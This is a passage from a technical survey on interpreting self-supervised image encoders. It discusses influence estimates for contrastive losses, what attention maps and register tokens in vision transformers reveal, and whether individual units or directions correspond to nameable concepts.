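These estimates can be poor even for classifiers. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a method that compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and combines the results from several trained networks. It compared attribution scores with those from datamodels, which researchers fit to the outputs of many networks trained on different subsets of the data. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the rank correlation with datamodel scores was 0.03 for influence functions, 0.00 for TracIn and 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks. A loss-based method that fails on a contrastive encoder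 may therefore have been nearly as unfaithful on classifiers.

### Why a contrastive loss doesn't fit the formula

The influence formula requires a loss that depends only on the removed example, but a contrastive loss also depends on the other images in the batch.

Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive, 0.8 to both copies of a similar photograph, and 0 to both copies of an unrelated one. At a temperature of 0.5, its loss is 1.09. Deleting the similar photograph lowers this loss to 0.29, even with the weights unchanged. We would miss this effect by subtracting only the deleted photograph's own loss terms.

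The discarded projection head is a separate problem. To handle an autoencoder's decoder, Crabbé and van der Schaar take gradients only with respect to the encoder's weights. If this approach were used with a projection head, the loss would still come from the head's output, so an image's score would be close to zero if removing the image changed only information that the head discards, such as rotation. Crabbé and van der Schaar saw no obvious way to extend loss-based methods to contrastive losses and left this to future work.

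### Neighbours and mixtures

The simplest representation-based method finds the $K$ training images with the nearest embeddings and weights them by closeness. SimplEx instead looks for a mixture of training embeddings that reproduces the test embedding. It chooses weights $\lambda^n$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert f(x)-\sum_n\lambda^n f(x^n)\Big\rVert,\qquad \lambda^n\geq 0,\quad \sum_n\lambda^n=1 .$$

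Suppose one coordinate of an embedding responds to dogs and the other to beaches, and a photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding $(2,2)$. The training set contains a dog indoors at $(4,0)$, an empty beach at $(0,4)$ and another dog on a beach at $(2,3)$. The image at $(2,3)$ is the nearest neighbour, but SimplEx gives it no weight, because an equal mixture of the other two reproduces $(2,2)$ exactly. The nearest neighbour and the mixture both correctly describe where the photograph lies among the training images.

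These methods need only embeddings, so batches and projection heads don't matter. Like label-free pixel importance, they also don't depend on the choice of axes. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested them on SimCLR with 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 1,000 test images. For each test image, they ranked the training images by importance and counted how many of the top-ranked ones shared its label. The most important images did so much more often than the least important ones. On the autoencoders, where they could apply both families, representation-based methods usually did better than loss-based ones.

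Label agreement is a weak test of importance. It confirms that SimCLR places images of the same class near each other, which probes had already shown. A picture of a cat could strongly affect the embeddings of dogs as a hard negative, but a method that correctly identified it as important would score worse on this test.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared nearest-neighbour scores across their digit networks. The scores correlated at 0.10 to 0.12 between autoencoders and 0.06 to 0.07 between an autoencoder and the classifier. They conclude that training with labels changes example importance more than switching between unlabelled tasks does. The gap is no larger than some standard deviations over five runs, which reached 0.04, so I would treat their conclusion as tentative.

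### Influence functions for contrastive losses

Later work repaired the formula by comparing whole training losses. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, estimate the change in the weights as

$$\theta^{-i}-\theta_*\approx H_{\text{total}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\big(L_{\text{all}}-L_{\text{without }i}\big),$$

where $H_{\text{total}}$ holds the second derivatives of the total loss. For a classifier, everything in the bracket cancels except the loss of example $i$, which gives the usual influence function. For a contrastive loss, the terms in which $i$ is a negative remain.

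We can estimate the effect on any number we choose by multiplying this change by that number's gradient. For an encoder, the similarity of two test embeddings would be a good choice because it bypasses the projection head and we can compare it across training runs even if their embedding axes differ.

Deng and colleagues ran their contrastive experiment on embeddings of the members of a small social network and did not test images. Their estimates of each member's influence had a correlation of 0.407 with the results of retraining without that member. Two rounds of retraining with different random seeds correlated with each other at only 0.419, compared with 0.955 or more for survival models, so the effect of removing one member depended heavily on chance.

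Deng and colleagues' method scored 0.407, which may be well below the best possible score. They use 0.419 as the upper limit, but if the noise in the two rounds is independent, a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate with one noisy round at $\sqrt{0.419}$, or about 0.65. The method took 109 minutes, compared with 204 for retraining.

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) introduced ECIF, which separates an example's influence as a positive from its influence as a negative. Removing a negative lowers another example's loss by approximately the negative's share of the softmax denominator. In the example above, this share is 0.55 for the similar photograph and 0.11 for the unrelated one. The paper's printed formula inverts this fraction, which would give the most weight to the least similar negatives. If the experiments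 used the printed formula, the part of the scores that measures influence as a negative is unreliable.

The experiments used CLIP models fine-tuned on image-text pairs. The researchers removed 10% of the pairs and compared a retrained model with one whose weights they had adjusted using ECIF. When they removed pairs at random from Food101, a collection of food photographs, accuracy was 84.93% with retraining and 84.87% with ECIF, which took about a tenth of the time.

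This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the retrained models scored between 84.80% and 84.93% whether the researchers removed random, "valuable" or "harmful" pairs, which left little change to predict. On Flowers102, accuracy was slightly higher after removing valuable pairs (68.23%) than after removing harmful ones (68.00%). ECIF did better when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 10 to 30% of the training samples. The eight pairs it ranked as most harmful were all mislabelled. But SimCLR has no captions to mislabel, so this test provides little evidence about encoders trained only on images.

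### An image's influence on its own embedding

A narrower question is how much a training image affects its own embedding. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* by training encoders with and without the images. They trained two encoders on the same 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave each another 5,000 that the other did not receive. An image's memorisation score measures how much closer together the embeddings of its augmented copies are in the encoder trained on it than in the other encoder.

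On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score was 0.339 for SimCLR and 0.327 for DINO, both with ResNet-50 encoders. Unusual images scored highest, and the highest-scoring images differed notably from those that supervised networks memorised most. This evidence is causal because the encoders differ in which images they saw, but it applies to groups of 5,000 images. The baseline is also imperfect, because images that neither encoder had seen averaged 0.10 rather than the expected zero in a check on a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches.

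Influence-SSL, which Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, estimates self-influence without retraining. It replaces the training loss with the cosine distance $d$ between the embeddings of an image and an altered copy, and computes

$$I=-\nabla_\theta d^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta d .$$

The distance involves no other images, which avoids the batch problem. For SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins, influence scores from two training runs correlated above 0.96. The five least influential CIFAR-10 cars for BYOL were all duplicates of one car, which makes sense, because removing one duplicate leaves the others in the training set.

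The most influential CIFAR-100 images mostly had plain black or white backgrounds. Harilal and colleagues infer that the encoders use backgrounds to judge similarity. But in the main experiments, the researchers made the altered copies by adding random noise, not with the crops and colour changes used in training, and noise is especially conspicuous on a plain background. In their analysis of a linear network, the influence score is −2 times the squared distance that the alteration moves the embedding. We could measure that distance without considering the training set, so a large score may reflect sensitivity to noise more than influence.

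The two studies also report conflicting results from removing the highest-scoring images and retraining. Harilal and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose for all three self-supervised methods but fell for a supervised network. Wang and colleagues found that removing the most memorised images reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The different scores may explain the conflict, as may the training method, since Wang and colleagues used a masked autoencoder for this test. Computing both scores for the same SimCLR encoders would show whether Influence-SSL predicts the measured effect of training on an image.

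### A near neighbour need not be a cause

Photographs taken after the encoder finished training may be just as close to an embedding as any training image, but they can't have shaped the embedding. An influential training image may lie far away, because it served as a negative example and pushed the embedding to its present position.

TRAK offers the clearest comparison between an example's nearest neighbours and the training examples that influence its embedding, using CLIP models trained on captioned COCO photographs. It treats the contrastive loss as two classification problems: finding the right caption for each image in a batch, and the right image for each caption. For each of 100 target pairs, the researchers removed the 400 training examples that a given method ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained the model ten times. Removing TRAK's top-ranked examples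 lowered the similarity between the target image and its caption by 0.36, while removing the nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11 and removing TracIn's top-ranked examples had no significant effect.

In one case, the nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score, which suggests that it weakened the association between the target image and its caption. Neighbours can influence that association, but in this test they were a poor guide to the most influential examples. The same experiment could be run on SimCLR by measuring influence on the similarity between two photographs. None of the studies above tested one image's influence on another's embedding by retraining an encoder that learned only from images.

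Some evidence from classifiers gives more support to using nearest neighbours. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, attributed predictions using distances in a self-supervised encoder's embedding space. They report that this rivals methods that may need as many as 300,000 trained models, and conclude that visually similar training images affect a prediction most. This may depend on the size of the training set. In experiments with image generators, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) found that the training images with the largest estimated effects resembled the output when the training set was small, but less so as it grew.

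*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) combines the two approaches by using DINO embeddings to find 10,000 candidate training images for each generated image, then ranking them with an influence estimate. This could save a lot of computation for contrastive encoders too, but a shortlist of neighbours would leave out any distant negatives that had shaped the embedding.

Correctly identifying an influential training image doesn't show which part of it mattered. For supervised classifiers, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) measures influence by the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of a training and a test image, then computes how this score changes with each pixel of the training image. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the resulting pixel map highlights the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog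 when it shows a dog. With a suitable contrastive influence score, the same kind of map could show whether a training photograph of an angler mattered because of the person or the fish.

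## What do attention maps of self-supervised transformers show?

Attention maps are the easiest tool to transfer from a classifier to an encoder, because a transformer computes the weights they display whenever it processes an image. The transformer first turns each patch of the image into a vector called a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 tokens. The model adds a 197th, the class token, whose final value often serves as the embedding. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately.

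For the attention step, the layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key $k$ and a value $v$. If $q$ is the class token's query and has $d$ coordinates, the weight that the class token gives to token $i$ is

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})} .$$

The layer mixes the values in these proportions, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, applies a linear transformation and adds the result to the class token. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. An attention map is the 196 patch weights from one head, usually in the last layer, laid out as a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged to the size of the image.

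### Outlines without labels

Caron and colleagues measured how well such maps match objects that people had outlined in VOC photographs. They kept the patches with the largest weights, up to 60% of the total weight, and compared this mask with the object using the Jaccard score, which is the area the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The table gives the scores, in per cent, for small transformers with two patch sizes.

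| Network | 16-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random weights | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

A score of about 22% means very little. If an object fills a quarter of the picture and the mask covers 60% of it at random, they share 15% of the picture and together cover 70%, which gives 21%. The supervised network barely improved on this, while DINO doubled it. (The paper's appendix repeats the scores for 16-pixel patches but gives the threshold as 80%, so one of the two percentages is presumably a misprint.)

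DINO's loss is not the reason, because other methods scored slightly higher than DINO on the same small transformer, with 46.3% for MoCo v2, 46.8% for SwAV and 47.8% for BYOL. *DinoTwins* (2025) describes the attention of a transformer trained with Barlow Twins as more diffuse than DINO's, based only on looking at the maps.

Different attention heads highlight different parts of an image, and the published comparison pictures show the head from each network that best fits the object's outline. That choice is reasonable for segmentation, but it only partly explains the embedding, because the other five heads of a small transformer also feed into it.

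### Supervised maps get worse in the later layers

In *Teaching Matters* (2022), Walmer, Suri and colleagues examined every layer of six larger transformers, all with 12 layers and 16-pixel patches. One was trained on class labels, and another was CLIP. DINO and MoCo v3 learned from augmented copies of images, and MAE and BEiT learned from images by reconstructing hidden parts of them.

In the last layers of DINO and MoCo, the average attention map over 5,000 photographs was a blob in the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. The supervised network and CLIP gave high weights to a few scattered patches. These patches were nearly the same across heads and layers but changed from image to image, and had no visible relation to the objects.

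The supervised network and CLIP had located the objects in earlier layers. When Walmer and colleagues scored the best head in each layer against object outlines, the scores of all six networks levelled off around layers 3 to 6. The scores of the supervised network and CLIP then dropped around the middle of the network, where the scattered patterns began. Caron and colleagues' comparison of last layers therefore exaggerates how much the networks differ in their ability to separate objects from the background, since a supervised transformer also does this but no longer shows it in its final maps.

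The supervised network's features kept improving in the same layers. A nearest-neighbour classifier using its last class token classified 83.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for DINO's. MAE's maps followed objects about as well as DINO's, but the same classifier reached only 45.2% with MAE's class token, which has no training objective of its own. Evidently, an attention map that outlines objects neatly is neither necessary nor sufficient for an embedding to carry a lot of class information.

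Walmer and colleagues also measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. In the later layers, this distance rose for the supervised network, CLIP, DINO and MoCo, but stayed lower for MAE and BEiT. Long-range attention therefore occurs with both supervised and contrastive training.

The six networks were trained on different data. The supervised one was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, CLIP on its own captioned images, and the other four on ordinary ImageNet. The researchers suggest that the scattered patterns may come from overfitting, because they were weaker in supervised networks with 32-pixel patches. Labels may therefore not be the only cause of the patterns.

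### Almost the same map for every patch

One can draw an attention map for any patch's query as well as for the class token's. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) drew patch maps for two transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet, one with MoCo v3 and the other with SimMIM, which learns by filling in masked patches. In MoCo's later layers, two patches from different places in a photograph had almost identical maps, both showing the shape of the object. SimMIM's maps highlighted the area around the chosen patch and changed with it.

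To measure this, Park and colleagues calculated the normalised mutual information between the query position $Q$ and the position $K$ that receives the attention:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I(Q,K)}{\sqrt{H(Q)\,H(K)}} .$$

$I$ is the information that one position gives about the other, and $H$ is the entropy of each position's distribution. The result is 0 if all patches have the same map and 1 if each patch attends only to itself. It was much lower for MoCo than for SimMIM in the later layers, which the researchers call "attention collapse into homogeneity". DINO and a version of SimCLR behaved like MoCo, while MAE and BEiT behaved like SimMIM. The attention comparison didn't include a supervised network, so we can't tell from it whether labels would have prevented the collapse.

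If a patch of sky has nearly the same attention map as the class token, the object outline in DINO's class-token map shows what the whole layer does with the image, rather than how the class token selects the object for the embedding. Walmer and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since averaging the maps of all the patches gave outlines about as good as the class token's.

When every patch receives much the same mixture of values, the link between a token and its place in the image also weakens. The layer adds nearly the same vector to each token, so the token for a patch of sky carries information about the dog below it. A later layer that attends to the sky token may be using that information about the dog.

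### Artefact tokens and registers

Some large transformers use background patches in this way. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright specks, mostly on uniform background, in DINOv2's attention maps but not in DINO's. In the largest DINOv2 network, the tokens at these positions made up about 2.4% of the total and had roughly ten times the norm of the others. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

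Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on single tokens. The long tokens held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did. A probe located them correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for ordinary tokens. But the long tokens held more information about the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft models, a classifier reached 79.1% accuracy from one long token and 17.1% from one ordinary token. They infer that the network reuses patches with redundant content to store information about the whole image.

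"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes adding a few register tokens, which, like the class token, belong to no part of the image. The network can store information in them, and their outputs are discarded. A single register was enough to remove the specks from the attention maps. With four, LOST, a method that finds objects from patch features without labels, improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on VOC 2007 photographs for DINOv2, and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, a supervised transformer. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, although the tokens with unusually large norms had disappeared there too.

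*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats these experiments and corrects two points. Long tokens also occur in small networks, and a speck in an attention map is not always a long token. The table combines both studies' findings for networks without registers.

| Encoder | Training signal | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | augmented copies | none |
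| DINOv2, small and base | augmented copies and masked patches | no long tokens |
| DINOv2, large | same | specks in attention maps; the studies disagree about long tokens |
| DINOv2, giant | same | specks and long tokens in the same places |
| DeiT-III | class labels | long tokens, even in small networks |
| OpenCLIP | captions | long tokens, even in the base size |

Both supervised and self-supervised encoders can therefore have artefacts. Of these families, only DINO lacks them, and its successor has them once it is large enough. The scattered patterns that Walmer and colleagues found earlier in supervised networks and CLIP may well be the same artefacts. Baxevanakis and colleagues say it is still unclear what starts them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces long tokens to particular neurons and removes them by editing those neurons' activations, so researchers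 can clean up an existing encoder without retraining it.

The specks in the map may accurately show where the class token gets its information, because the token at the patch of sky stores facts about the image. People usually treat the specks as noise because they wrongly assume that a token still represents the pixels at its position. Registers move this information to tokens outside the patch grid, which makes the map cleaner but not necessarily a fuller account of the embedding.

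### What the weights leave out

Even when every token represents its own patch, attention weights only partly determine the output. In a given head, patch $i$ contributes its attention weight times its value vector, $a_iv_i$, but the map shows only $a_i$. Suppose a dog patch has weight 0.7 and value $(1,0)$, and a grass patch has weight 0.3 and value $(0,4)$. The dog is more than twice as bright on the map, but the contributions are $(0.7,0)$ and $(0,1.2)$, so the grass changes the class token more. If both patches had the value $(1,1)$, the map would explain nothing about the output, which would be $(1,1)$ for any weights.

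The attention step also adds to the class token's existing vector instead of replacing it. If the token enters the last layer as $(6,2)$, it leaves the attention step as $(6.7,3.2)$, and most of that vector comes from earlier layers, which a last-layer map doesn't show. The small network after the attention step can then amplify or cancel any part of the vector. Attention rollout tracks information through the network by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, but it still leaves out the value vectors.

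*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) concludes that the clean attention maps of large transformers with registers do not reflect the global image representation. The maps show only the part of the representation that the class token draws from patches. In one reported case, this part is completely orthogonal to the version that includes the registers. Information can also bypass the map through the connection that carries the class token forward from the previous layer.

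Such maps omit a considerable share of the attention. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* reports, from 2026 measurements, that the class token gives about 20% of its attention to registers in DINOv2 and 28.7% in layer 11 of DINOv3. Here too, attention weights don't measure dependence. In both networks the registers' share grows gradually from the middle layers, whereas classification accuracy appears abruptly in layers 10 and 11. Replacing registers with zeros is a poor test of how much the network needs their content, because the later layers received nothing like a zero vector in training and the disturbance grows from layer to layer. Swapping in registers from another photograph would be a gentler test.

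Much of the computation may not involve attention. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) replaced attention in DINOv2 with networks that process each patch separately, with little loss of performance, although the first and last stages could still combine patches. In most layers of the original network, patches attended mainly to a few close neighbours, unlike the long-range attention of MoCo and DINO. The replacement's performance shows how much patch-by-patch processing can achieve, and attention maps don't record that processing. It doesn't prove that the original network made no use of attention.

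### A better tool or different features?

The advantage in outlining objects has lasted into newer networks. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), masks from DINOv2's attention maps matched objects better than those from DeiT-III or CLIP, with or without registers. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) instead illustrates the network's features with maps of the cosine similarity between one patch's final vector and all the others. These maps deteriorated during long training of networks with more than about 300 million weights, but an additional training phase called Gram anchoring restored them. A similarity map includes the effects of the value vectors and all the layers, so it describes the patch features better than an attention map does. It shows which patches the encoder represents alike, but not which ones determine the image embedding.

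All these comparisons score attention maps against objects that people have marked. A claim about faithfulness would require masking the patches with the highest weights and comparing the latent shift in a self-supervised and a supervised transformer, and none of the comparisons does this. Self-supervision makes attention maps match objects better, but there is no good evidence that it makes them better explanations. The maps are more useful as evidence that these encoders learn, without labels, queries and keys that separate an object from its surroundings. A supervised transformer also learns to do this, in its earlier layers.

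## Do units and directions match concepts that people can name?

If an attribution or attention map highlights the wheels of a bicycle, we still don't know whether the encoder has a feature for wheels, for circles or for thin metal spokes. To find out, researchers have tried to match words to single units, to directions that combine many units, and to clusters of images with similar embeddings.

### Labelling one unit at a time

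*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known way to label units automatically. It treats each convolutional unit as a tool for outlining one concept. The test pictures come from Broden, a collection in which people outlined objects, parts and materials or labelled whole pictures with a scene or texture. A program also assigns each pixel one of eleven colour names. The labels cover 1,197 concepts in total.

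The procedure for unit $k$ has five steps:

1. Run the network on every picture $x$ and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the picture and keep the area above the threshold. This area is the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare the mask with the labelled area $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$, using the intersection over union (IoU):

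$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|} .$$

5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's masks cover 5,000 pixels in total, wheels cover 10,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000/12,000, or 0.25, and the unit counts as a wheel detector. The sums for each concept include only pictures that have labels in that concept's category, such as textures. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, the number of different concepts its units detect.

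The method needs no class scores, gradients or training, so it runs unchanged on a contrastive encoder with convolutional layers. It also sets a separate threshold for each unit, so it can handle differences in feature magnitude that can make a threshold taken from a classifier unsuitable.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked the labels in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by asking people to look at the 15 pictures that activated a unit most and judge whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained with labels to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the phrases that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only the units that people had found interpretable, which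 were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer. The automatic labels were less descriptive for textures than for objects and other high-level concepts. This matters for self-supervised networks because their labels in the first comparison were mostly textures.

### Few object detectors in 2017, many detectors in 2021

Bau and colleagues dissected ten AlexNets trained without labels, on tasks such as colouring greyscale photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that accompanies a frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. An AlexNet trained with labels on Places365, a collection of scenes, had the most unique detectors. Bau and colleagues concluded that a self-supervised task is much weaker than a large labelled dataset at producing interpretable units.

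These results suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires. The colouring network received only colourless pictures and developed almost no colour detectors. The sound network developed some detectors for people and cars, which make characteristic noises. But none of the ten tasks was to produce similar representations for augmented copies of a photograph, so we can't use these results to predict which detectors a SimCLR or MoCo encoder will develop.

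Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *UniMoCo*, provide a more relevant comparison. Their method extends MoCo v2 so that it can use labels for any share of the training images. As in supervised contrastive learning, images with the same label count as positives. The loss is

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{\text{positives}}\;\sum_{\text{negatives}}\exp(s^{-}-s^{+})\Big),$$

where $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are similarities already divided by the temperature. With a single positive, this is InfoNCE. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the labels, and compared them with an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy. The 0% network is simply MoCo v2.

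The number of detectors in the last convolutional stage rose steadily with the share of labels, and even MoCo v2 had more than the cross-entropy classifier. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels. Dai and colleagues conclude that labels are not critical to a network's interpretability.

MoCo probably has more detectors than the cross-entropy classifier because of its contrastive loss or something else in its training recipe, not because it was trained without labels. Among the contrastive networks, adding labels increased the number of detectors. The contrastive network trained with all the labels also had more detectors than the classifier, although both used the same labels and had almost the same linear-probe accuracy (76.4% and 76.5%).

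The two counts may behave differently because each unit gets only one name. For example, if one unit has an IoU of 0.10 for "dog" and 0.08 for "grass", and another has 0.09 for "dog" and 0.07 for "wheel", both are named "dog". The layer then has two detectors but only one unique detector, even though three concepts passed the cut-off. Dai and colleagues offer this explanation and call for a better measure.

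The 2017 and 2021 results conflict less than they seem to. Colouring a photograph may require little more than recognising fur, grass and brick, as Bau and colleagues point out, whereas recognising the object in two crops of a photograph often helps a network match them. Bau and colleagues' complaint was also specifically about object detectors, while Dai and colleagues' main result was about detectors of all kinds. A network that gained 100 texture detectors and no object detectors would improve only on Dai and colleagues' count.

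Architecture may also have contributed, although each study used a single architecture to compare training methods. Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in ResNets than in AlexNets. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer also produced many more detectors, while accuracy stayed about the same. An AlexNet may have too few units for an unlabelled task to produce many object detectors. Training details also matter. Adding batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of unique detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. A difference in detector counts between a contrastive encoder and a classifier is therefore hard to interpret unless the two share nearly everything except the labels.

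### How much overlap is enough?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) criticises Bau and colleagues for setting the IoU cut-off as low as 0.04 without explanation, and notes that even their best examples reach only about 0.30. In the ResNet, only a small fraction of the units passed the cut-off. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while up to 37 units shared the name "airplane".

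How strict the cut-off is depends on the size of the concept. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels. The table shows how much of the mask must fall on a concept to reach an IoU of 0.04, assuming the mask also covers 0.5% of the pixels in the pictures used for that concept.

| Share of pixels covered by the concept | Share of the mask that must fall on it | Share expected by chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
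| 0.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 19.2% | 2% |
| 5% | 42.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 10% |
| 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |

A unit can pass the low cut-off for a small concept even if 92% of its mask lies elsewhere. Such a unit responds to the concept far more than chance would predict, but calling it a detector would be misleading. For a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit with a typical mask can pass, even if the whole mask lies inside the concept. The cut-off is therefore too generous for small objects and too strict for large areas such as sky. A fairer measure would be the share of the mask that falls on the concept, compared with the share expected by chance.

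Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by reporting that other values change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. This supports their ranking of training methods, but it isn't evidence that any particular unit's name is accurate.

Freiesleben also argues that a unit represents a concept only if it overlaps with the concept and removing it impairs what the network does with that concept. In a follow-up study he discusses, removing units lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. He counts this as evidence against the idea that single units represent concepts, and predicts that a ResNet would lose little of its ability to recognise airplanes if all 37 airplane units were removed. However, small losses from removing some of the units could also mean that the remaining ones serve the same function.

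Because a contrastive encoder has no "airplane" score, the test can use the similarity between two images instead. The inner product of their embeddings $h$ and $h'$ is $\sum_k h_k h'_k$, so setting unit $k$ to zero in both lowers it by $h_k h'_k$. If a "wheel" unit has the value 2 in two photos of cars and their inner product is 40, the unit contributes 4, or 10%. We can then check whether its share is much smaller for pairs of photos without wheels. Kauffmann and colleagues ran a related test when they removed five text-sensitive channels from CLIP and restored its accuracy on trucks with a logo.

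An encoder with few detectors can still perform well. Freiesleben describes experiments in which researchers penalised units during training for responding selectively to particular classes, and in some cases the network's accuracy improved. Unit labels are the wrong tool for a network whose units don't match words, however it was trained.

### Pictures made to excite a unit

Network Dissection can only find concepts on its list. Activation maximisation needs no list. It starts from a random picture and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the activation $a_k$ of one unit:

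$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_k(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. A person then looks at the resulting picture and tries to name what it shows. The method needs only a unit and its gradient, so it also works on an encoder without any changes.

Sadrtdinov, Chirkova and Lobacheva (2021), in *On the Memorization Properties of Contrastive Learning*, compared SimCLR with supervised training by making pictures for randomly chosen channels in each part of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For both networks, the pictures progressed from simple patterns in early layers to complex ones in later layers. Some of the supervised network's pictures showed recognisable parts of objects, such as a horse's head, while the SimCLR pictures seemed less interpretable. The researchers suggest that SimCLR has to learn more general patterns that survive heavy augmentation.

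This is weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds of training, because it rests on the researchers' impression of a few channels in networks trained on tiny photographs. SimCLR also had a different optimiser and stronger augmentations than the supervised network, including colour changes and blurring. Augmentations can matter a lot, as two other networks in the same experiment show. Both learned random labels, unrelated to what was in the photographs. Their pictures looked like noise without augmentations and were smoother with them. A smooth, natural-looking picture is therefore not evidence that a unit has learned a concept.

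The pictures also vary with choices unrelated to the encoder. Freiesleben discusses a unit from earlier work for which slightly different starting points and objectives produced pictures of cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar problem with newer methods. It compared the four dataset images that activated a neuron most with pictures from three image-generation methods, and found no single concept that fit them all. The paper takes this as a sign that the neuron mixed several factors, and recommends studying features from learned dictionaries instead.

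That paper also used GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, to score sets of four generated pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly they shared a concept. Automatic scoring makes it practical to compare thousands of SimCLR channels with thousands of supervised ones, without researchers picking the examples. But a language model, like a person, may give a high score to pictures that look alike for reasons unrelated to the unit. One could check its scores by having it name the concept, then measuring whether the unit responds more to new photographs of that concept.

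In Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiment, SimCLR's embeddings of photographs from the same class lay close together, although its channels looked hard to name. An encoder can evidently carry information about horses without a single channel for horses, if it spreads that information over many channels.

### Are the coordinates special at all?

There is a mathematical reason to expect this spreading in the output of the projection head, because rotating all the projections together leaves InfoNCE unchanged. The loss depends only on the inner products of normalised projections, and a rotation $Q$ satisfies $Q^{\top}Q=I$, so

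$$(Qz)\cdot(Qz')=z^{\top}Q^{\top}Qz'=z\cdot z' .$$

For example, suppose a picture of a dog has the projection $(1,0)$ and a picture of an empty beach has $(0,1)$. The first coordinate detects dogs and the second detects beaches. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the projections are $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$. The second coordinate no longer distinguishes the pictures, and the first mixes evidence for dogs with evidence against beaches. The head can produce this rotation by changing the weights of its last linear layer, so the loss does not favor coordinates that match concepts people can name.

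The class scores of a supervised network can't be rotated freely, because the labels tie each score to a class. If an image has scores of 3 for "zebra" and 0 for "horse", a softmax over these two classes gives "zebra" a probability of 0.95. Rotating the scores by 45 degrees makes both of them 2.12 and lowers the probability to 0.5.

The argument does not apply to every method without labels. DINO's softmax singles out the axes of its head's outputs in the same way. Barlow Twins does not fix the axes at a perfect solution, even though its loss compares coordinates one by one. At that solution, all the coordinates are uncorrelated and each agrees across the two copies of an image, and any rotation preserves both properties.

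For the encoder's own embedding, the difference between the two kinds of training is much smaller. If we replace the embedding $h$ with $Qh$ and the weights $W$ of the next layer with $WQ^{\top}$, that layer's output is

$$WQ^{\top}Qh=Wh ,$$

exactly as before. This works for the first layer of a projection head and equally for the last layer of a classifier. Labels fix the axes of the class scores, but they don't directly fix the axes of the embedding.

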